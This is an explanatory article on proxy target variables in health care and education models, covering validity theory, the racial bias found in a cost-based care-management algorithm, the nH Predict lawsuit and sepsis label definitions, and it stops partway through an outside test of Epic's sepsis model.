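# Proxy target variables in predictive models for health care and education

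## What a proxy target variable is and what it means for one to be valid

A proxy target variable is a recorded outcome that a predictive model learns to predict because nobody recorded what its users care about. Hospitals and schools use predictive models to decide whom to help first, such as which patients should get a call from a nurse or which pupils should get a tutor. They need to know how much care a patient needs or how much a pupil has learned, but their databases hold bills, admissions, test marks and enrolment dates. Developers pick one of these as a proxy, and the model's usefulness then depends partly on how closely the proxy tracks what users need to know. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical examples of what the records lack, a patient's "healthcare need" and the "authenticity" of a student's writing.

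### Features, labels and scores

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will need follow-up care after they go home. Its records do not show this need, but they do show whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days. The hospital's analysts therefore take several years of past discharges and list, for each patient, facts that staff knew on the day of discharge, such as age and the number of admissions in the past year. These facts are the features. The analysts also list whether each patient was readmitted, which is the target variable, also called the label. A program then searches for a formula that turns the features into a number as close as possible to the label across all the past patients. This procedure is called supervised prediction because the outcomes of the past cases are known. For a patient going home today, whose outcome is not yet known, the formula gives a score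 between 0 and 1.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write X for the features and Y for the outcome. The score then estimates R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome for somebody with those features. If the outcome is a quantity, such as a sum of money, the score estimates its average, E[Y | X]. A hospital that can make only a limited number of calls sets a threshold t and calls everyone whose score is above it.

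This notation does not include need, which is the construct, meaning what one wants to know but cannot read from the records. Readmission is a proxy for need, and because the hospital uses it as the label, it is a proxy target. Six invented patients show how these quantities can differ, though the hospital would not have the data in the last column.

| Patient | Age | Admissions in past year | Score | Readmitted within 30 days (label) | Needed follow-up care (construct) |
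|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 4 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 66 | 3 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| C | 74 | 3 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| D | 70 | 1 | 0.4 | no | no |
| E | 52 | 1 | 0.2 | no | no |
| F | 58 | 0 | 0.1 | no | yes |

Patient B came back for a minor operation that the surgeons had booked in advance. Patient F, who lives two hours' drive away, grew steadily worse at home and did not come back.

### Two ways to be wrong

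Analysts commonly grade such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three of the six patients came back and three did not, which makes nine pairs. The patient who came back has the higher score in all nine, so the AUC is 1. If we grade the same scores against need instead, the positive cases are A, C and F. A outscores all three patients who needed nothing, C outscores two of them, and F outscores none. That is five pairs out of nine, an AUC of 0.56, which is slightly better than guessing.

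Calibration is the other common check. A model is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For example, if 30 per cent of city patients with a score of 0.3 are readmitted, then so are 30 per cent of rural patients with that score. The outcome is again the label, so if rural patients tend to stay at home when they are ill, a model can be perfectly calibrated on readmission even though rural patients are sicker than city patients at every score. Liu and colleagues mention a real algorithm that looked well calibrated across racial groups on health care costs but not on more direct measures of need.

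A model can fail in two largely unrelated ways. First, it can predict the label badly, because there are few records or the features are only weakly related to the outcome. The AUC on patients held out of training will reveal this, and more data or a better algorithm may fix it. If the patients have changed since the analysts collected the data, only a test on more recent patients will show the problem. Second, the model can predict the wrong label well. An analyst who sees only the hospital's columns cannot discover this, and a better fit may not help and may even make it worse. For example, if the analyst adds the distance from each patient's home to the features, the model will predict fewer readmissions among distant patients, because they seldom return. The fit to readmission may well improve across the hospital's records, while patients like F, who are ill and live far away, drop further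 down the list.

Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that nobody can observe from those that somebody could measure but, for practical reasons, does not. For example, the hospital could send a nurse to assess a few hundred discharged patients and compare the findings with the scores. What a pupil has learned is harder to measure, because it can only be inferred from the pupil's performance, which also depends on other things.

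The word "prediction" makes it easy to overlook whether a proxy is valid. Guerdan and colleagues take up Mussgnug's argument about analysts who estimate poverty from satellite images and say that they are "predicting poverty". These analysts are measuring poverty that already exists. Calling the work prediction replaces the question of whether they have measured poverty with the much easier question of whether the model reproduces an existing poverty figure. The choice of label matters whether a model forecasts an event or measures something that already exists. Some of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed forecast later events, such as cardiovascular risk over ten years, while others used the same techniques to score a present quality of a student's essay.

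### The criterion problem

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before machine learning, when they checked whether their tests picked good employees and good students. They judged a test by its correlation with some later outcome, which they called the criterion and which played the role that the label does now. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together.) For the first half of the twentieth century, many of them thought this correlation was enough to make a test valid. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Guilford's remark of 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". A developer who reports only an AUC takes much the same view.

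Somebody has to choose the criterion, and can choose badly. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of work on that choice in personnel psychology, starting in 1917. Two terms from this literature are still the most useful for describing what goes wrong. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, takes them from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. A criterion is deficient if it omits relevant parts of what one wants to know, and contaminated if it includes irrelevant ones. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* adds that deficiency includes elements nobody thought of when choosing the criterion, so even a careful list of known omissions can't show that nothing else is missing. In the hospital's records, patient F is a case of deficiency and patient B is a case of contamination.

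University admissions are the standard example. Wilson (1983), in *A Review of Research on the Prediction of Academic Performance*, found that studies of whether admissions tests work had most often used the first-year grade average as their criterion. Wilson doubted that one year's grades are a sufficient or representative sample even of a student's academic performance. They cover even less of what universities say they want. Camara, Liu and Mattern (2025), in *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*, list leadership, an appreciation of lifelong learning and the ability to benefit from the education among the desired outcomes, and complain that institutions rarely state their goals in a form that anyone could validate. Some goals also concern the class as a whole, such as having enough musicians and enough chemists, and an individual student's grade average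 can't measure those.

Grades are contaminated as well, because two equally able students can end the year with different averages if one of them took harder courses. *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity* measured this effect using more than 5 million grades from 167,816 students. Admissions test scores and high school grades explained 30 to 40 per cent less of the variation in grade averages than in individual course grades. If they explained 30 per cent of the variation in course grades, for example, they would explain only about 20 per cent of the variation in averages. A flawed target can therefore make predictors look worse than they are, as grade averages did here.

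The choice of criterion can affect which students a college admits. *Criterion-Based Approach to Reducing Adverse Impact in College Admissions* followed 836 students at 10 universities. The researchers added measures of qualities other than academic ability to the usual predictors and weighted them all to predict kinds of student performance other than first-year grades. This meaningfully changed the ethnic makeup of the group that would be admitted. Because the predictors and the criterion changed together, the whole difference cannot be attributed to the criterion. But the weights depend on the criterion, and the study concludes that the performance dimensions behind it should reflect the institution's values.

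### Construct validity

If every criterion is open to doubt, checking a measure against a criterion is not enough to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) started from this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its intended construct, and they thought investigators had to study it whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured.

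In one of their illustrations, a psychologist wants to know whether people who count the dots in a certain figure are showing "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated the patient as rigid. Asked to explain the rating, the psychiatrist admits that the patient was rather easy-going, but recalls the patient leaning over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, so in such a situation, they wrote, "the criterion is no more valid than the test".

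Cronbach and Meehl proposed spelling out how the construct should relate to other things, then checking as many of these relations as possible. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That alone does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition. But suppose it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition then becomes a poor explanation. The argument never reaches certainty, and Cronbach and Meehl insisted that the task was to state the degree of validity. They sketched a calculation for a supposed test of creativity. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is no part of creativity as defined, then at least 0.40²,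 or 16 per cent, of its reliable variation is irrelevant. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, then 0.60², or 36 per cent, is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The relevant part is therefore somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent.

People can also come to trust a proxy more than the standard they first judged it by. Cronbach and Meehl observed that people first accepted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and that it turned out to be so much more regular than that sense that nobody now corrects it by touch.

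*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a procedure for checking part of this, which is to measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. A measure should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not agree too well with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). Measures often failed these tests badly. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The correlations depended far more on the method of measurement than on the trait. Hospital and school records may have the same problem, since two labels from one billing system may agree because of how the system records things.

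### From testing to machine learning

Little of this reached computer science until Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set it out for researchers who study the harms of automated decisions. They argued that many of those harms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, meaning the measurable quantities that developers substitute for the construct and the assumptions that connect the two. Developers tend to confuse the construct with its operationalisation and treat the recorded label as "ground truth", so nobody states or tests the assumptions.

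Jacobs and Wallach described seven aspects of construct validity, six of which are in the table. The seventh, hypothesis validity, is whether a measure supports known hypotheses about the construct, and some traditions merge it with predictive validity. The examples about teachers also come from Jacobs and Wallach and concern "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores.

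| Kind of validity | What one asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A respected New York City teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and nothing else? | Pupils' test scores leave out whatever good teachers do that the tests do not touch. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | A fifth-grade teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. |
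| Discriminant | Does it mainly capture some other construct? | Marks on a mathematics test full of long word problems may follow reading ability. |
| Predictive | Does it go with other things that ought to accompany the construct? | Patients with a high score for frailty should fall more often than others. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | School districts used the scores in decisions about jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. |

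Individual teachers' stories can illustrate a kind of failure but cannot show how common it is. When two measures disagree, the error may lie in either one or in the idea of the construct itself, as Cronbach and Meehl warned. Jacobs and Wallach pointed out that agreement can also mislead, because the measures may share a flaw. For example, readmissions and total days in hospital would agree about patient F, who contributes to neither.

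Jacobs and Wallach use "predictive validity" to mean that a measure is related to relevant things that its developers did not build into it. They expressly distinguish this from accuracy on new data, which is what a reader from machine learning is likely to think the term means. A hospital could have a readmission model with an AUC of 0.95 on new patients and still learn nothing from it about which patients die at home.

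Consequential validity differs from the other entries in the table because it concerns how a measure is used as well as what it means. Jacobs and Wallach took it from Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treated validity as a single overall judgement with six aspects, one of which was the consequences of using a score. Including consequences makes the concept less tidy, but it suits models that decide who gets help, because a label can change the behaviour of the people whose records will supply the next round of training data.

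The vocabulary has since spread. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies a software toolkit, teaches construct validity using Jacobs and Wallach's paper, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their list to language models that grade the output of other language models. According to Guerdan and colleagues, people in predictive modelling most often raise construct validity when they ask whether the target variable reflects what the developers care about. Yet *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in text analysis in which researchers still compute a distance between documents and rename it "novelty" or "creativity" without sufficient validation.

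## Health care costs as a measure of health need

Hospitals across the United States used the commercial algorithm that Liu and colleagues mention, which looked well calibrated on costs but not on need, to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to its scores for patients at one large academic hospital, along with the features, the label and the patients' medical records. Outsiders seldom get all of these, because most such algorithms are proprietary. With only the scores and medical records, the researchers could have shown that equally ill patients got different scores but would have had to guess why.

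*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier summary of the same work, reports that the product affected the care of over 70 million people. Industry estimates suggest that all tools of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

### The programme and its score

The extra care was a "high-risk care management" programme for patients with complex health needs. These patients get additional primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who coordinate their treatment. The programme is expensive, so a hospital can offer it to only a few people. The hospital looks for those with the greatest need, assuming that they will also benefit most.

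The hospital scored its patients during each enrolment period. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked the patient for the programme. For a score between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's primary care doctor received some background data and was asked to consider whether the programme would help.

The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical expenditure in the following year, so the risk score predicted spending, which served as a proxy for health need.

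The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Many appear in more than one year, so there are about 100,000 patient-years. The patients' average age was 51. About 71 per cent had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. Everyone was insured, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the differences that follow.

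### Two calibration checks on one score

A score R is calibrated across Black and White patients if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where Y can be any outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues first set Y to the patients' health in the following year, measured by the number of active chronic conditions, and then to their costs in that year.

| Outcome in the following year | Patients compared | Black | White |
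|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Total costs | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs for Black and White patients with the same score differed by only 3 or 4 per cent, but at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. A manufacturer that compared only costs would reasonably have concluded that the algorithm treated both groups alike.

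A count of conditions does not show how severe they are, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score on these measures too. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for HbA1c. Black patients also had higher cholesterol and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

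The programme could have distorted this comparison by making enrolled patients much healthier, because their later records would then understate how ill they would have been without it. The researchers ran several tests for such an effect and ruled out a large one.

### Why equal costs hid unequal illness

Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), and they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. But among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. If equally sick patients had cost the same in both groups, Black patients would have cost about $2,700 a year more than White patients on average. Lower spending at the same level of illness removed two thirds of that difference, leaving $902.

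An invented example shows how this gap affects a score. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a year's bills, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients who are equally ill. White patients with four conditions then cost $12,000 on average, while Black patients with the same average cost have an average of 4.6 conditions. A formula that predicts everyone's bills correctly will give all these people the same score. Leaving race out of the features does not prevent this, since the features include the previous year's costs, which already reflect the lower spending. Better prediction does not help either, because, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

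Part of the $1,801 gap arose because Black patients tended to have conditions that cost less to treat. When the researchers held constant the particular conditions each patient had, instead of just their number, the gap shrank by more than a third, to $1,144. This is the better estimate of how much less the health system spent on Black patients who had the same diagnoses.

Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients, but made almost twice as many emergency visits.

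The data do not show what caused the gap, so the researchers drew possible explanations from earlier studies. Insured patients may still lack transport to a clinic or be unable to leave a job or a child. Patients who reach a doctor may still receive less care. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted noticeably more of the recommended preventive care. Mistrust of the health system and doctors' mistaken beliefs about Black patients' pain tolerance may also reduce the care that patients seek or receive.

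### How the simulation reached 46.5 per cent

To estimate how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated the swaps until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

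These figures are the percentage of the selected group who were Black, not the percentage of Black patients who would have received help. The simulation ranked people by the illnesses they turned out to have in the following year, which no algorithm knows at enrolment. The 46.5 per cent therefore measures how far the scores departed from health, and a real replacement for the algorithm would probably have changed the group less. The next experiment supports this, because a model that had to predict illness in advance selected a group that was 26.7 per cent Black.

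### The experiment with three labels

If the choice of label caused the problem, changing only the label should reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those due to emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each model on a random two thirds of the data and evaluated it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

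| Label | Share of all total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best at identifying the outcome it was trained on, but the other two were never more than 4.4 percentage points behind. The researchers describe the three models' performance as notably similar. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Two scores can be very similar across all patients and still put different patients in the top 3 per cent, the group that qualified automatically.

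The differences in performance look larger in relative terms. If a hospital switched from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions, the patients it selected would account for about a quarter less of total spending and about 40 per cent more of the chronic illness. Whether that is an improvement depends on the programme's purpose. The selected patients' share of avoidable costs would barely change, falling from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent.

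The group with the most Black patients also had the most chronic illness, which rules out the possibility that the model reached 26.7 per cent by picking Black patients at random. Without the figures on chronic conditions, the larger share of Black patients would not prove that the label was better.

### What the doctors corrected

The algorithm did not make the final decision for most patients. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for enrolment, and they had information about their patients that was not in the claims data. Of the observations in the sample, 1.3 per cent led to enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of the enrolled patients were Black, compared with 11.9 per cent of the whole sample.

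To estimate how much doctors' decisions affected the share of enrolled patients who were Black, the researchers simulated enrolment by drawing patients at random within each percentile of the score, at that percentile's actual enrolment rate. The simulated group was 18.3 per cent Black, less than one percentage point below the real figure. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. But they also report a P value of 0.83 for this difference, so chance could easily have produced it, and the doctors may not have corrected any of the bias.

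When the researchers then replaced the lottery with a rule that chose the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, the Black share rose to 26.9 per cent. Dropping the original score and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health raised it to 29.2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because the simulations ignored administrative rules that applied to real enrolment, such as the exclusion of nursing home residents. Even so, it gives hospitals little reason to expect human review to make up for a badly chosen label.

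### The manufacturer's new label

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing these analyses. The company repeated them on its national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

Together they then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, features and training procedure. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. Some reduction was to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers measured the remaining bias by counting conditions. The size of the reduction is still informative, because the new label also included cost and the change required no new data or algorithm.

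When the paper appeared, the researchers and the company were still working on a version for a future release, so the 84 per cent figure comes from a test on stored records. Neither this test nor the experiment with three labels measured whether a different label made patients healthier.

### The case for cost

Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice. The programme aims at least partly to save money, and it might save the most on patients with the highest future costs. The rest of the industry also predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models.

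Cost is also a practical measure because every insurer records it and it puts all kinds of treatment on a single scale. A simple count of conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure, whereas a year's spending usually shows the difference.

Total cost is a questionable label even for a hospital whose only aim is to save money. According to evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive hospital care, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who will need a costly operation next year whatever anyone does has a high predicted cost but offers the programme little to save. Avoidable cost fits the financial aim better, and in the experiment, using it instead of total cost also raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1 to 21.0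 per cent.

In an earlier summary, the researchers attributed the problem to "the choice of labels, not their measurement". Insurers had recorded the costs correctly, and the algorithm predicted spending as intended. The label was wrong only as a measure of health, which matters more to patients and society than to whoever pays for care. In the older terms of personnel psychology, cost is a contaminated criterion for need because it also reflects how easily a person gets care. Since access differs between Black and White patients, the contamination becomes label bias, an error that differs systematically between groups.

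In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of the researchers behind the study, later described the mechanism more generally as training on "mismeasured proxy variables". They argue that it is harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. The predictions agreed with the recorded outcomes in the hospital's data, so comparing the two, which is the obvious way to look for bias, would not have revealed it.

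### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

The alternative label, a count of chronic conditions, has a related weakness because a condition enters the records only after the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. If Black patients get less care than equally ill White patients, the count will miss some of their conditions. A model trained on this count would then repeat part of the error it was supposed to remove.

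Two years before the study of the cost algorithm, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both outcomes and features imperfectly. They argued that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. They gave the example of stroke, which a hospital database records only if the patient goes to hospital, a doctor suspects a stroke and tests for it, and somebody enters the diagnosis. The label can therefore miss strokes, even though stroke seems a much more solid label than "need" because it is a physical event that either happened or did not.

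A model trained on recorded diagnoses can learn who gets diagnosed as well as who falls ill. If people who attend cancer screening are also quicker to go to hospital when an arm goes numb, more of their strokes will be recorded, and the model will treat past screening as a sign of high stroke risk. Someone who avoids doctors will then get a low score, even if their blood pressure has been dangerously high for years.

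Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, measured disparities in how often emergency department doctors in Florida miss strokes. They could do this because a stroke can often be identified afterwards, even if the emergency department sent the patient home with another diagnosis. Doctors were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. A model trained to predict the first diagnosis would learn from records that omit strokes more often for Black patients than for others.

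Diagnosing stroke in an emergency is very different from routinely recording diabetes or high blood pressure, so these figures cannot be applied directly to the cost algorithm. If missed diagnoses followed the same pattern, the true gap in health at the 97th percentile would be wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. This would strengthen the finding that the cost label was biased, but weaken the claim that using a count of conditions instead corrects the bias. The recorded gap could also be too wide, because Black patients made more emergency visits and each visit is an opportunity to record a condition. Laboratory results, which do not depend on doctors recording the right diagnosis, also showed Black patients in worse health, although they exist only where a doctor ordered the test.

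### Past length of stay in nH Predict

Insurers face a similar problem with the many older patients who leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, because they have to decide how many days of this post-acute care to pay for. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool for patients in Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. It then projects how many days of care the patient should need.

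The database records how long earlier patients stayed, but a patient may leave before recovering because a relative can look after him at home or because the insurer has stopped paying. If insurers' past decisions cut stays short, a projection based on those stays will be too low. The projection will also be close to an average, and many patients will need longer. This does little harm if staff use the projection for planning, but if they treat it as a limit, patients who recover slowly will lose their coverage too early.

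The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota on 14 November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used the projections to cut off care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reported that the plaintiffs call the system too rigid. Potter adds that internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the projections would have influenced how long patients stayed, and comparing projected with actual days would have made the model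 look excellent even if it measured need badly.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate". The plaintiffs base this figure on appeals, about 90 per cent of which succeeded. But they also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients who lost their cover, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won, leaving 9,980 cases unreviewed. This is a problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are available only for people selected by an earlier decision. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the others could be much lower than 90 per cent. Appeals also often succeed elsewhere in Medicare Advantage. According to figures Potter cites for 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of all denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

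UnitedHealth has responded in court mainly with legal arguments. *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Class Action Complaint* (2023) asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs had no valid claim. According to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the company's formal answer of March 2025 listed 23 defences, including that federal law overrides the claims and that patients had not first used the other remedies open to them. UnitedHealth could win on these arguments without the court deciding how well past stays measure a patient's need.

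In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that the plaintiffs could pursue their claims for breach of contract (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*), but found that federal law overrode several others. The surviving contract claims concern only breaches of the plans' own coverage terms (Midpage, 2025, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). On 10 August 2026 the company asked to add another defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed the request a week later. At that point both sides still had to submit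 their expert reports, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

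## Sepsis alerts and cardiac arrest forecasts whose labels depend on treatment

Doctors' decisions can shape labels just as insurers' decisions can, even when the doctors are only trying to treat their patients well. Sepsis alert software learns from records in which doctors' orders help determine who counts as having sepsis. The problem is worse for forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest, because many patients die when doctors and families end life support, and nobody can find out whether those patients would have woken up.

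### No clear starting time for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4 per cent with each hour's delay in treatment, so hospitals want a warning before their doctors notice any signs of sepsis.

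Doctors cannot easily tell when sepsis begins, because no single test detects it and its signs vary from patient to patient. Karandeep Singh, who studies sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan, says in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

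Developers therefore need a rule that finds sepsis in old records and sets its start time. The table shows four common rules. The SOFA score grades how badly a patient's organs are working.

| Label | What the records must contain | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | A code for sepsis on the hospital's bill | Payment |
| Sepsis-3 | Antibiotics and a body fluid culture close together in time, and a change of at least two points in the SOFA score | Research and model development |
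| SEP-1 | At least two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ dysfunction | Judging the quality of US hospitals |
| Adult Sepsis Event | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Public health surveillance |

Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require a doctor to suspect an infection and act on the suspicion. *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (2023) describes how this worked in a public prediction contest in 2019, which used a version of Sepsis-3. The time of suspicion was when the doctor first ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, provided that the other followed soon enough. The patient had sepsis if the SOFA score changed by two points between 24 hours before that time and 12 hours after it. Sepsis started at the time of suspicion or the time of the SOFA change, whichever came first.

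Suppose that a patient's organs fail at 8 p.m., raising the SOFA score by two points. The sepsis label depends on when the doctor orders antibiotics and cultures. If the doctor orders them at 2 p.m., sepsis is labeled as starting at 2 p.m. If the doctor orders them at 10 p.m., it is labeled as starting at 8 p.m. If the doctor is worried early and orders them at 6 a.m., the score rises 14 hours later, outside the window, so the patient is labeled as not having sepsis. The patient gets the same label if the doctor never orders them.

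*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) found that patients with a suspected or confirmed infection had a 98 per cent probability of a positive Sepsis-3 label. If the features show that a doctor suspects an infection, a model can therefore reproduce most of the labels without learning anything about how sepsis develops.

The starting time is also later than many doctors would want to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. For such patients, a model that correctly predicted the label four hours ahead would still be three hours late. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when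 reading a case for a survey than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

### The first outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many US hospitals use, and in 2018 it released a sepsis model that hundreds of them adopted. The model, a form of logistic regression, regularly updates a score between 0 and 100 throughout a patient's stay. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company describes about 50 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders.

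Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objects to both choices. Departments and hospitals bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. A model trained on these labels also learns to predict which cases clinicians recognise and when, although clinicians are known to miss cases.

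Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 at Michigan Medicine, whose data Epic had not used to build the model. The researchers replaced Epic's label with one that combined the criteria for the Adult Sepsis Event with a version of SEP-1 that also required a diagnosis code. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

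The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The hospital had set alerts to go off at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At this threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only 843 of the stays with an alert (12 per cent) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

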